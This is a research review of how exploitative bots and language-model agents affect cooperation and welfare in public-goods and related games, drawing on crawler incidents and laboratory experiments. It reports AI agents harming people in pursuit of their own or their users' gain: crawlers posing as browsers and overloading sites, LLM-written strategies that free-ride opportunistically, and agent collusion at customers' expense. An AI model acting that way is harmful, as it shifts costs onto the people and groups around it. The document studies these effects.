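# Effects of exploitative AI agents on cooperation and welfare in multi-agent social dilemmas

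## What is an exploitative agent, and how does it change what a group earns?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group does better by defecting (refusing to make a sacrifice that would benefit the group, and keeping the private gain), yet all of them do worse if all defect. Depending on the dilemma, defecting is better for the individual either whatever the others do or only as long as enough of them cooperate. Overfishing is the textbook example. Researchers have long studied social dilemmas with human players, but some of the players are now machines. An exploitative agent is an automated player whose strategy lets it gain at the expense of others' cooperation. It can be a bot, which is a simple program that follows a fixed rule, or a language-model agent, which uses a large language model to produce its moves or its strategy.

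Web crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk, have already put small websites in this position. SourceHut is a company that hosts open-source software projects for anyone to read. In March 2025, it reported a week-long disruption from crawlers gathering text to train language models, and it blocked several cloud providers outright, including Google and Microsoft (SourceHut, 2025). In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, the company's founder, Drew DeVault (2025), reported dozens of brief outages a week and estimated that fighting crawlers took 20 to 100% of a working week. SourceHut's *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025) describes another disruption that December. When the problem recurred in June 2026, SourceHut (2026) switched off a large part of its web service to keep the rest running.

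The public archive of Linux source code has the same problem, which Ryabitsev (2026) quantifies in *Creepy crawlies*. The site receives about 6 million requests a day for individual changes to the code, and by a generous estimate 2% of its traffic is legitimate. Of the 90 processor cores that serve the archive, 14 to 16 only generate pages for scrapers. Anyone can copy the same material in full with a single command, which puts a fraction of the load on the server.

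The crawlers' operators also have a stake in these sites. Each saves effort by fetching pages the crude way, but if they all do it, the site slows down or its administrators lock parts of it, for everyone. Cooperation would be fairly easy to define. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) sets out draft rules that require a crawler to obey the site's file of instructions for automated visitors, identify itself and keep to a rate that does not slow the service for others. The rules also forbid collecting data for model training without permission, so a crawler that did this would break them even if it met the other requirements. Because the crawlers pose as ordinary browsers, administrators can only infer their purpose, though the inference is reasonable.

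The crawlers are simple programs. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite the SourceHut outage and then imagine a similar situation with AI assistants. Many assistants share an online service with limited capacity. Each can send requests aggressively for its user or hold back, and if too many are aggressive, everyone waits. Users don't have time to approve each request, so the outcome depends on the policies the assistants follow.

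### Four games

Experimenters strip such situations down to games with exact payoffs. Four of them carry most of the evidence.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) defines the game more generally as one where defecting alone earns a player more than mutual cooperation, which earns more than mutual defection, which earns more than cooperating alone. With the numbers above, defecting earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so a player who meets the other only once has no selfish reason to cooperate. But the pair's total drops from 6 to 5 when one defects and to 2 when both do. Repeating the game changes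 the reasoning, because a player can then make cooperation depend on what the other did last time.

The linear public goods game extends this to groups. Each of n players holds an endowment and puts some or all of it into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits the result equally, whoever paid in:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (r / n) × all contributions

In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) state that a public goods game is a dilemma when 1 < r < n, where r is the factor that multiplies the pot and n is the number of players who share it equally. Each token contributed makes the group richer because r is above 1, but the contributor gets back less than a token because r is below n.

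In the collective-risk game the benefit comes all at once or not at all. A disaster looms, and the group averts it only if at least m players contribute. In the version of Willis and colleagues a player who keeps the contribution has 1 extra, and everyone receives k if the group reaches the threshold:

payoff = (1 if the player defects) + (k if at least m players cooperate)

In a game with four players, a threshold of two and k = 2, a player earns 3 by free-riding and 2 by contributing if two others already contribute. If only one other contributes, joining in meets the threshold and earns the player 2 rather than 1, so defecting is not always best. The group earns the most, 10, when two players contribute and two free-ride. It earns 8 when all four contribute, 4 when none do, and the least, 3, when one player contributes alone and misses the threshold.

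The common-pool resource game adds memory, since today's greed shrinks tomorrow's harvest. With a stock S, a restrained player takes S/(2n) and an intensive one takes S/n. Whatever stock S′ remains then regrows, up to a capacity K:

next stock = S′ + 2S′ × (1 − S′/K)

Suppose four players share a stock at its capacity of 16. If all show restraint, each takes 2, and the remaining half grows back to 16. If all take intensively, the stock is gone after one round and never recovers. If only one takes intensively, the stock declines slowly. That player takes 4 in the first round, and the next round starts at 13.5. If nobody changes course, the stock falls toward 7. At that level the intensive player takes only about 1.8 a round, less than the 2 it would get if everyone showed restraint.

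### Kinds of exploitative agent

The simplest exploiter is the constant defector. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put a bot that contributed nothing in all ten rounds into groups with three people. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models and used a written profile to instruct some agents to defect every time. A constant defector is easy to program, and easy to spot when players can see each other's moves.

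An opportunist defects when it can do so without consequences. Willis and colleagues print several such strategies written by language models. One, by Claude Haiku 4.5 for the public goods game, defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates only if enough others have just cooperated, and even then only with some probability. For example, in a group of four where the other three all contribute, it contributes half the time in these middle rounds. Another, by GPT-5.4 Mini, starts by defecting and cooperates only after a steady majority of the others have contributed. If fewer than half of the others contribute for two rounds in a row, it defects in every remaining round.

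The extortioner cooperates often enough that the other player does best by always cooperating, but it keeps a fixed, larger share of the surplus. Someone who looked only at its cooperation rate might mistake it for a decent partner.

Some exploitative agents are told only to favour their user. This category describes where the behaviour comes from, and such agents usually act as opportunists. Willis and colleagues asked three models for strategies that were "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish", and for others described by words such as "prosocial". They then ran each strategy against every possible history of a four-player game. In the public goods game, the selfish strategies cooperated 8 to 14% of the time, depending on the model, and the prosocial ones 39 to 68%. Even a mild word like "individualistic" produced strategies closer to the other selfish ones than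 to the prosocial ones. None of the prompts asked the models to harm anyone. This kind of agent is probably the most relevant to deployed assistants, since people want an assistant to look after its user.

Most laboratory evidence comes from people interacting with bots, while most of the newer simulations involve only language models. How a person reacts to a program that never contributes does not establish how a language model would react, or vice versa.

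### One group of four

The experiment by Mutzner and colleagues has four players, one of them a bot, with 100 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.5.

If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 400, grows to 600 and pays each player 150. If the bot keeps its 100 tokens, the pot holds 300, grows to 450 and pays each player 112.5, so the bot ends up with 212.5. If the three people then also stop contributing, everyone keeps 100.

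| | Bot | Each person | Three people together | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 150 | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Only the bot keeps its tokens | 212.5 | 112.5 | 337.5 | 550 |
| Nobody contributes | 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The drop from 600 to 550 is the direct loss, the welfare lost through the exploiter's own defection. It equals the 50 tokens that the bot's 100 tokens would have gained in the pot. The indirect loss is the further damage when others cooperate less in response. It can be as much as 150 tokens, the drop from 550 to 400. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others have contributed more, but how far a real group's contributions fall after one member free-rides has to be measured by experiment.

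This count treats a token in the bot's account as worth the same as a token in a person's. If only the people's earnings are counted, three quarters of the loss is direct, compared with one quarter for the whole group. The three people lose 112.5 tokens at the first step, 62.5 of which go to the bot and 50 of which are lost to the whole group. They lose a further 37.5 at the second step. The bot gains 62.5 tokens by defecting but loses 112.5 if the people follow suit, which leaves it 50 worse off than if it had contributed all along.

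Counting the bots' earnings can reverse the advice to the people in the group. With one free-riding bot, the three people earn more by all contributing (112.5 each) than by all stopping (100 each). If a second free-riding bot replaces one of them, the remaining two earn only 75 each by contributing, so as a pair they should stop. But the total for all four players is 500 if the two contribute and 400 if they stop, so someone maximising total welfare would advise them to keep contributing.

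Whether that is absurd depends on who receives the machine's earnings. A bot's tokens in a laboratory are just a number on a screen, but a deployed agent's earnings belong to whoever runs it, and that person's gain presumably counts for something. The opposite mistake is to leave out people the agents affect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoopEval* that cooperation between agents that disregard everyone else can be collusion, which benefits the colluders and lowers welfare overall. For example, two sellers' agents might cooperate to keep prices high, which benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

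The crawler case involves both direct and indirect losses. The direct loss is the 14 to 16 cores that crawlers keep busy. The indirect losses began when the administrators responded. Ryabitsev describes a puzzle that every visitor's browser must now solve, which was at one stage hard enough to make phones uncomfortably warm. He says the administrators are also switching off features that use too many resources to leave open to scrapers, so honest visitors lose them too.

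### Measuring the damage

Totals from different games don't compare directly, since 550 tokens in one game and 5 points in another mean nothing side by side. Willis and colleagues therefore use welfare efficiency, which rescales the total so that 0 is the worst the game allows and 1 the best:

efficiency = (actual total − worst total) / (best total − worst total)

In the four-player example the worst total is 400 and the best 600, so a group with one free-riding bot has an efficiency of 0.75. This rescaling can change how bad a result looks. Chen and colleagues placed five persistent defectors among 104 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff per move was 1.538, more than 30% below its level without them. On a scale from universal defection, which yields 1, to universal cooperation, which yields 3, efficiency fell from about 0.6 or higher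 to 0.27, so the group lost more than half of its gains from cooperation. Efficiency does not measure how earnings are divided, so the score of 0.75 does not show that the bot received 212.5.

The cooperation rate, the share of moves that are cooperative, is easier to collect, and many studies lead with it. It has a trap built in, because it falls as soon as defectors enter a group even if nobody else changes. With GPT-5.5 the rate in the same experiment went from 0.954 to 0.830. Five agents in 104 that switch from near-constant cooperation to none would lower it by about 0.05. The remaining 0.08 or so must come from the other 99 cooperating less. (This is a rough estimate, since agents had different numbers of partners. Chen and colleagues make the separation themselves only for their experiments on opinions.)

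More cooperation does not always increase welfare. In the collective-risk example, full cooperation has an efficiency of only 0.71 because two of the four contributions are wasted. Willis and colleagues found that groups made up mostly of strategies with the prosocial instruction over-contributed and earned less than groups with an even mix.

Cooperation can also rise without improving welfare because enforcing it is costly. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled populations in which players tend to copy whoever earned more and can pay to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced more welfare, since punishment costs both players while a reward benefits its recipient. When an outside institution did the punishing, at a rate of three units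 of harm per unit spent, welfare peaked with cooperation at roughly 80%, and harsher penalties increased cooperation but reduced welfare. Nguyen and colleagues have since proved for a related model that the welfare-maximising incentive is either zero or close to a specific level that can be calculated. These results come from mathematical models, but any group that defends itself against an exploiter faces the same risk of spending more to restore cooperation than the exploiter was taking.

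Trust should be measured separately from contributions, because it is a belief about what others will do and contributions are only weak evidence of it. Mutzner and colleagues showed participants the group's total after each round but not individual contributions, so a person could see that someone was holding back without knowing whom to distrust. They measured trust, fairness and group cohesion in a separate survey after the games. The moves of language-model agents are also weak evidence of trust. In one exchange reported by Chen and colleagues, an agent whose partner had defected twice cooperated again in the third round, and its stated reason was to test whether mutual cooperation was still possible. Counting cooperative moves would not distinguish such a test from cooperation by an agent that was confident its partner would cooperate.

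## How can one defector lower the cooperation of everyone else?

When one member of a linear public goods game stops contributing, the others' incentives don't change. Each token they contribute still lowers their own payoff and raises the group's total by the same amounts as before. If they now give less, they must be reacting to what they have seen. They might be matching what others give, coming to expect less from the group, copying whoever earns the most, or retaliating.

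### Matching what others give

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) tested directly whether people match each other's contributions by asking 44 students in Zurich to commit in advance, with money at stake. The students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one member of each group whose table would count, and the ordinary contributions of the other three determined which row applied, so any row could cost the student money. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a purely selfish player should have entered zero in all 21 rows.

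Thirteen students did exactly that. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less the more the others gave, and three fitted none of these patterns. Even the conditional cooperators tended to favor themselves. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and just 12% of the entries in conditional cooperators' tables were higher than what the others gave.

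The sample of 44 students was small, but the result has been replicated. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and used stricter definitions of the types. Conditional cooperation was still the main pattern and free-riding was still frequent, while people who gave a substantial amount whatever the others did were very rare. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of such studies that found 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free-riders and 10.4% with the rise-and-fall pattern.

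If 19.2% of people are free-riders, about 57% of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one before any bot joins. A bot that never contributes therefore resembles a common kind of group member. It is more consistent, though, because even the 13 students who wrote only zeros in their tables gave 2 tokens on average in their ordinary contributions.

Researchers disagree about why people match others' level of cooperation. Some attribute it to a sense of fairness, while others think many participants misunderstand the game. Hausladen and colleagues consider the question unresolved. Defection can spread under either explanation, but the reason people match may affect whether they match a machine as they would a person.

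The tables record only intentions, so they don't show whether selfish members actually lower others' contributions. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) tested this with only human players in *One bad apple?*, first identifying each person's type and then choosing who played with whom. Groups with more selfish members earned less, partly because those members gave less. Conditional cooperators also gave less the more selfish players their group had. Telling participants which types were in their group did not change these results.

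### Expecting less

Players in most public goods games choose at the same time, so someone who wants to match the others has to guess what they will give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured these guesses. Their 140 participants filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds, in new random groups each time. They earned a small payment for correctly guessing the others' average contribution. Contributions and guesses fell in all six sessions, even though there was no bot. The average contribution started at about 8 tokens out of 20 and dropped by roughly 0.6 tokens a round.

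A participant's new guess about the others' contributions was close to a weighted average of what the others had just given (weight about 0.42) and the participant's own previous guess (about 0.57). One round of low contributions therefore moves expectations less than halfway toward that round's level, but a member who free-rides every round keeps lowering them.

Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to find out what drives the decline. When simulated players updated their guesses as the real ones had but contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed level. When the players instead used the participants' actual tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Giving everyone the same average table, which removed the free-riders as a separate type, made little difference until the last rounds. So falling expectations continue a decline but don't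 start it. Cooperation can decline without any free-riders if each member gives slightly less than they expect from the others, though free-riders speed up the decline.

Because cooperation also declines in all-human groups, the indirect loss from an exploitative agent is the difference between the decline in a group with the agent and the decline in an all-human group. A researcher who compared only the first and last rounds would attribute to the agent a drop that would have happened anyway.

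The decline is sometimes small. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) had 2,591 Honduran villagers play ten rounds in fixed groups of five, for stakes that were large relative to local incomes. Average giving fell only from just over 7 to about 6 lempiras out of 12. Contributions split early into a high path and a low one, and players rarely switched later. Sustained high giving became much more likely once about 60% of players had given above-average amounts in the first few rounds. This may partly reflect generous people starting high and staying there. But if early giving does set the path, a defector matters most at the start and in a group already close to that 60% threshold.

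### Copying and retaliating

In the earlier example of one free-riding bot among three people, the bot earned almost twice as much as each person. Anyone who copies the highest earner will therefore stop contributing, even if they have no wish to match others and no grudge against the bot. Han and colleagues built such copying into their population models.

The evidence that people do this is indirect. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, studied online groups of about 20 people, each linked to some of the others. Players had to either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. Players saw their neighbours' choices but not their earnings. Defectors with more cooperative neighbours were more likely to start cooperating. Three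 earlier experiments found no such effect, but they did display earnings. Jordan and colleagues suggest that seeing defectors earn more than cooperators may have cancelled the effect, though the games also differed in their payoffs.

Retaliation works differently because the retaliator may be willing to lose money. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to punish each other. Players punished free-riders heavily despite gaining nothing material from it, and punished them more harshly the further they fell below the group's standard. Most public goods games don't let players punish each other directly, so they can retaliate only by ceasing to contribute. As *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) points out, a player cannot withhold cooperation from one member of a group without affecting all of them.

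Suppose one of the three people in the example withholds 100 tokens to retaliate against the bot. The bot and the two people who contributed everything each lose 37.5 tokens, so two thirds of the damage to others falls on people who did nothing wrong. Those two then see a second member giving nothing, and they may retaliate in turn. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, retaliation harms only the defector.

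The retaliator in this example also gains 62.5 tokens, so an observer cannot tell retaliation from greed by looking at contributions. Matching and lowered expectations produce the same drop in contributions. Telling these causes apart takes extra measurements, such as Fischbacher and Gächter's paid guesses about what others would contribute.

### A small model of contagion

A simple model shows how much matching alone can reduce contributions. In a group of four, everyone contributes everything in the first round. After that, each person contributes 0.9 times the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. The 0.9 is the slope, which measures how closely people match.

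In an all-human group, contributions fall to 0.9 times their previous level each round, so 59% is left after five rounds. If a bot that always gives zero replaces one person, each remaining person sees what two people and the bot gave, so the average they respond to is two thirds of the average human contribution. Human contributions then fall to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 times their previous level each round, and 8% is left after five rounds.

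A bot that always gives everything has the opposite effect. If x is the share that each person contributes, the next share is 0.9 × (2x + 1)/3, so contributions stop falling at x = 0.75. In the all-human group, they would keep falling toward zero.

The following table shows results for other slopes. The last two columns give the welfare lost compared with an all-human group, over ten rounds with 100 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. The direct loss comes from the contributions the fourth person would have made.

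| Slope | Left after five rounds, all human | Left after five rounds, with zero bot | Direct loss (tokens) | Indirect loss (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 13% | 500 | 1,058 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 8% | 326 | 604 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2% | 162 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.4% | 100 | 75 |

At a slope of 0.9, the indirect loss is almost twice the direct loss. At 0.5, it is smaller than the direct loss because the group's cooperation would have collapsed within a few rounds even without the bot.

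A single defector can also have little effect when people give part of their endowment unconditionally. Suppose each member of a four-person group gives half of their endowment plus half of the others' average contribution. The group then stays at full contribution, and if a bot that contributes nothing replaces one member, the remaining three people settle at 75%. A defector does the most damage in a group whose members match each other closely and give nothing unconditionally, because their cooperation depends entirely on what they see each other do.

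Estimates of the slope depend on how it is measured. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, the average table has people giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for every token the others give on average. At that slope, an all-human group would end up giving about 1.7 tokens out of 20 and a group with a zero bot about 1.3, a very small difference. But the same participants matched others' giving more closely when they played the game, and combining the paper's estimates gives a slope of roughly 0.77. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, found a similar gap in the prisoner's dilemma, where people's answers to such conditional questions were more selfish than their behaviour in simultaneous play would predict. In Honduras, Papamichalis and colleagues estimated that giving followed the rest of the group's previous contributions almost one for one. A slope of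 0.9 is therefore plausible but toward the upper end.

The model probably exaggerates the speed of the collapse, because it has people respond only to the last round. Suppose they expect full contributions at first, then update by putting a weight of 0.42 on what others gave in the last round and 0.58 on their previous expectation, close to Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates. After five rounds, 37% of contributions remain with the zero bot and 76% without it. The bot still halves what people give, but a group has more time to notice and respond.

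### What the model leaves out

Not everyone gives less when others do. A few of Fischbacher and Gächter's participants filled in tables offering more when the others gave less. Even one steady contributor helps a great deal. If one of the three people always contributes everything, the other two settle at 43% despite the zero bot, whereas with three matchers contributions head toward zero. However, Thöni and Volk found that such people are scarce.

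When the benefit depends on reaching a threshold, making up for a defector's missing contribution becomes the selfish choice. In the collective-risk example, two contributors out of four were enough. If all four contribute and one defects, the group only avoids a wasted contribution. If just two contribute and one defects, the group loses most of what it had earned, but a free-rider then gains by contributing instead. The damage from one defector therefore depends on how many contributors the group can spare and whether someone replaces the defector in time.

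The model's players also treat every shortfall as equally informative, but real contributions are noisier. Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people and classified 21.4% of the people as "Switchers", who often move back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Switchers often return to cooperating after a brief defection, so a group that waits a little can avoid an unnecessary breakdown in cooperation. But waiting only prolongs the exploitation if an agent never stops defecting.

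Whether members can see individual contributions or only the group's total should also matter. If the three people in the model could see who gave what, they could ignore the bot and match only each other, which would raise the factor from 0.6 back to 0.9. People don't necessarily use the information this way. Jordan and colleagues cite an experiment in which blurring individual decisions, while still reporting the group average accurately, had no significant effect on cooperation. Visibility can also help because people are more likely to cooperate when others can observe their choices, according to the experiments that Perc and colleagues review.

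Finally, the model's players cannot leave. In one condition of the experiment by Jordan and colleagues, 30% of pairs were chosen each round, and one member of each chosen pair could form or cut the link. Cooperation held steady in that condition but declined when links were fixed or only 10% of pairs were chosen. Yet defection was contagious in all three conditions. Across them, the estimates imply that a cooperator's odds of defecting in the next round roughly double if one of four neighbours defects rather than none. Cooperators with a bad neighbour would often have done better to keep cooperating and cut the link when they could. Jordan and colleagues suspect that many preferred to retaliate immediately, which hurt all their neighbours, rather than wait for a chance to cut the link that might not come.

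## Do people contribute less when a bot in their group free-rides?

When experimenters put a free-riding bot into a group, they decide who defects and for how long, so the bot's behaviour cannot be a reaction to the people around it. Such experiments are therefore the cleanest test of whether one free-rider makes others contribute less, but their results conflict. Mutzner and colleagues detected no drop in people's contributions, while an earlier experiment, in which people could see what each neighbour gave, found a clear drop.

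### One bot among three people

As in the earlier worked example, each group in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues had three people and a bot. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The screen labelled it as either a human or an AI, giving six combinations of label and strategy. Participants did not know the bot's strategy and saw only the group's total and their own payoff.

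The researchers predicted that the free-riding bot and the AI label would each lower contributions, but neither effect appeared. In all conditions, people's contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. Groups with the fully contributing bot tended to give the most, followed by groups with the free-rider and then groups with the matching bot, though contributions largely overlapped. In the main regression, however, people grouped with the free-rider gave 1.1 tokens more than people grouped with the full contributor, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 tokens less to 6.7 tokens more.

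The evidence about the label is stronger than the evidence about free-riding. For the label, Mutzner and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect of a given size. The test ruled out any label difference larger than 5 tokens, though they had not registered it in advance. They ran no such test for the bot's strategy, so we know only that they did not find a difference there.

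The published interval also probably understates the uncertainty, because the paper's regression accounts for repeated decisions by the same person but not for shared groups. The analysis covers 236 people, but members of a group react to each other for ten rounds, so they are not independent observations. The 246 people who finished the game formed 82 groups, or about 27 for each bot strategy and 13 or 14 for each combination of strategy and label. The paper reports about 40 independent observations per combination because it counts people rather than groups.

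The experiment could easily have missed a fall in average contributions from 40 tokens to 33. Participants' average contributions had a standard deviation of about 21 tokens. With that much spread, a simple comparison between the free-riding and fully contributing bot conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 tokens if participants' averages are independent, or about 12 tokens if averages within the same group have a correlation of 0.3.

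Drop-outs are a smaller worry. Of the 310 people who began the game, 64 did not finish, partly because the software ended it for a whole group when one member left. The final sample was spread almost evenly over the three strategies, so free-riding bots probably didn't drive people away on a large scale. If they had, the remaining groups would have been unusually tolerant.

### What the regression may have removed

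The regression predicts each person's contribution from their own last contribution, what the others gave in the last round, and the bot's strategy. The paper does not specify whether "the others" include the bot. If they do, a free-riding bot lowers the others' average, and the regression attributes any resulting drop in people's contributions to "others' contributions" rather than to the bot's strategy. The strategy coefficient would then measure only any additional reaction to the bot and leave out most of the effect the researchers were looking for.

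In a rough calculation covering both cases, people gave 0.14 tokens more in a round for each extra token the others had given on average in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token they themselves had given.

If the average includes the bot, replacing a full contributor with a free-rider lowers the average of the other three members by 33 tokens, so each person gives about 4.7 tokens less in the next round. The coefficient of 1.1 offsets part of this, leaving a drop of 3.6 tokens. The drop grows to about 6 tokens within a few rounds because people also partly repeat their own last contribution and respond to one another. The confidence interval for this estimate runs from a drop of about 15 to a rise of about 3. If the average excludes the bot, the estimate is a rise of about 2 tokens, with an interval from a drop of 8 to a rise of 12. Both intervals are too narrow because they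 don't account for shared groups or for uncertainty in the two slopes.

The experiment rules out a collapse in contributions, but not a drop that would matter to a group giving about 40 tokens each. It also had no all-human groups of four, so it could not measure the indirect loss. Since people gave about 40 tokens on average, replacing a person with a free-riding bot removes about 40 tokens rather than 100. If the slopes stayed the same, the effect on the others would be two fifths as large.

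### How much contagion the slopes allow

The two slopes together show how far a person eventually moves when the others' average changes for good: 0.14 / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.19 tokens per token. In the simple model of matching described earlier, people in a group of four with a slope of s settle at different levels depending on the bot. The gap between a group with a full contributor and one with a free-rider is

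gap per person = 100 × s / (3 − 2s)

| Slope | Where it comes from | Predicted gap per person (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Mutzner and colleagues, regression | 7 |
| 0.43 | Fischbacher and Gächter, conditional tables | 20 |
| 0.77 | Fischbacher and Gächter, actual play | 53 |
| 0.9 | The worked example of contagion | 75 |

The data are clearly inconsistent with gaps of 53 or 75 tokens, and even a gap of 20 looks unlikely. The model's steep slopes, which make one free-rider so destructive, do not fit these groups. People's contributions depended mostly on something other than what the rest of the group did. Taken literally, the regression predicts that a person would settle at about 35 tokens even if everyone else gave nothing.

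Mutzner and colleagues suggest that feedback about the total diluted the bot's behaviour, since the bot was only one of four members. But the bot still had a large effect on the total. If three people give 40 tokens each, the total is 120 with the free-rider and 220 with the full contributor, and each person earns 37.5 tokens less per round with the free-rider. Participants also estimated their group's contributions accurately, with a median estimate of 40.8 tokens compared with a true median of 41.0. They could not tell who was responsible, but they could have matched the group's average, so there must be another reason why they barely did.

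In the survey, people who believed their group included an AI trusted their teammates about as much as people who believed everyone was human. The paper does not report whether trust differed between the bot's strategies, so it does not show whether a free-riding bot lowers trust.

Even at the pessimistic end of the range, the bot's own free-riding reduces the group's welfare more than the drop in people's contributions does. When a bot keeps its 100 tokens, the group loses 50 tokens a round. The group loses another 9 if each of the three people then gives 6 tokens less, or another 22.5 if each gives 15 less.

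### When people can see who gives nothing

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) gave players much more information. They recruited people online to play ten rounds in networks of 24, where each player had five neighbours. Each player received 10 points a round. For every point a player contributed, that player and each neighbour received 0.4 points. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had given.

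In 30 of the games, a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions. Each bot contributed all 10 points every round in 13 of these games and nothing in the other 17. Suri and Watts placed the bots so that almost every person had exactly one as a neighbour. They also ran 23 all-human games for comparison, a baseline that Mutzner's experiment lacked. They used five network layouts, from four separate groups of six to a random network. In every layout, people contributed more than in the all-human games when the bots contributed everything, and less when the bots contributed nothing.

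The paper shows the size of these effects only in charts, but it reports how much extra giving the cooperative bots produced. For each point the bots gave beyond what people in their positions normally gave, the 20 people together gave between 0.8 and 1.38 extra points, depending on the layout. With five people to each bot, that is about 0.2 points per person. In the separate groups of six, the figure was 1.04, which corresponds to a matching slope of about 0.57, three times the slope in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues.

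There is no matching figure for the free-riding bots, but Suri and Watts concluded that people were as likely to lower their contributions when others gave little as to raise them when others gave a lot. If the two responses were equally strong, a free-rider's neighbours together cut their contributions by about as much as the free-rider withheld.

This estimate is based on fairly little data. All the games drew on one panel of 152 people, and four of the five layouts had only two games each with free-riding bots. Some people played dozens of times, but experience does not seem to have distorted the results much, since people who had played as many as 40 games gave about as much as newcomers.

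### Does the damage travel further?

When a person gives less because of a bot, their other neighbours could respond by giving less too, spreading the drop from person to person. Suri and Watts tested for this kind of spread in 20 more games, but only with bots that contributed everything. They placed the four bots in two adjacent pairs, which left some people two steps from the nearest bot. Those people gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games, so generosity did not spread beyond direct neighbours. People with two generous bots as neighbours also gave less than people with one, though still more than people with none. Some players apparently saw very generous neighbours as a chance to free-ride.

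The lack of a detectable effect two steps from the bot is not very surprising. With a slope of 0.57 and five neighbours, a person gives only about 0.11 points more when one neighbour gives an extra point. If a bot raised its neighbour's contribution by a whole point, the next person's contribution would change by about a tenth of a point out of 10, which 20 games could not reliably detect. Matching of this strength fades almost completely after one step, so a single free-rider should mainly harm the people who deal with it directly.

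Suri and Watts contrast their finding with Fowler and Christakis's claim that cooperation spreads across three steps. That claim came from an experiment that reshuffled the groups every round. In that experiment, a person who keeps giving more to later groups after meeting a generous one counts as a link in the chain, even though part of the spread is that person's own habit. Both findings can be right, because a free-rider in a fixed network mostly affects its neighbours, while in shuffled groups those neighbours go on to contribute less in their next groups.

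Free-riding might also spread more easily than generosity. The reanalysis by Jordan and colleagues, which covers fixed and changing networks without bots, gives some support for this. One defector among four neighbours roughly doubled a cooperator's odds of defecting, but one cooperator among four raised a defector's odds of switching to cooperation by only about 37%. In the networks that changed fastest, defection was contagious throughout, but cooperation was not detectably contagious in the first few rounds. So the finding that generous bots did not influence people two steps away is only weak evidence that free-riding bots would fail to do so too.

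The weakness of the reanalysis is that the experimenters didn't control who defected. A neighbour may have defected in response to the person's own earlier choices, or both may have reacted to the same bad start. Jordan and colleagues reduce this problem by looking only at changes from one round to the next, but they don't eliminate it, as using bots with fixed strategies does.

Habit also slows the spread of defection. Smith, Zheng and Gelman (2022), in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, fitted a simple model to the data behind that reanalysis and data from a later experiment. They estimate that a person who cooperated in round four has about an 80% chance of cooperating in round five if everyone else also cooperated in round four, and a 75% chance if only three quarters of the others did. The gap is small in a single round, but it widens because people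 who stop cooperating tend not to start again. If the others' behaviour stayed the same, the model predicts that people would cooperate about 65% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second. The paper's bots appear only in simulations, so it provides no evidence on how people react to them.

### Selfish people instead of bots

In the "bad apple" experiments, where the free-riders are people, de Oliveira and colleagues found that conditional cooperators give less when their group includes selfish members. Their 2009 draft describes 102 people in fixed groups of three, who played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. Each contributed token returned half a token to every member. After each round, players saw only their own payoff. From that they could work out the other two members' combined contribution, but not who had given what, so people can react to a free-rider they cannot identify.

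The harm was gradual. In the draft, de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that cooperative members had far more influence than selfish ones as long as the selfish ones were not a majority. One reason may be that the selfish members did not always defect. They had said beforehand that they would give nothing, or almost nothing, whatever the others gave, yet even groups made up entirely of selfish members contributed a surprising amount.

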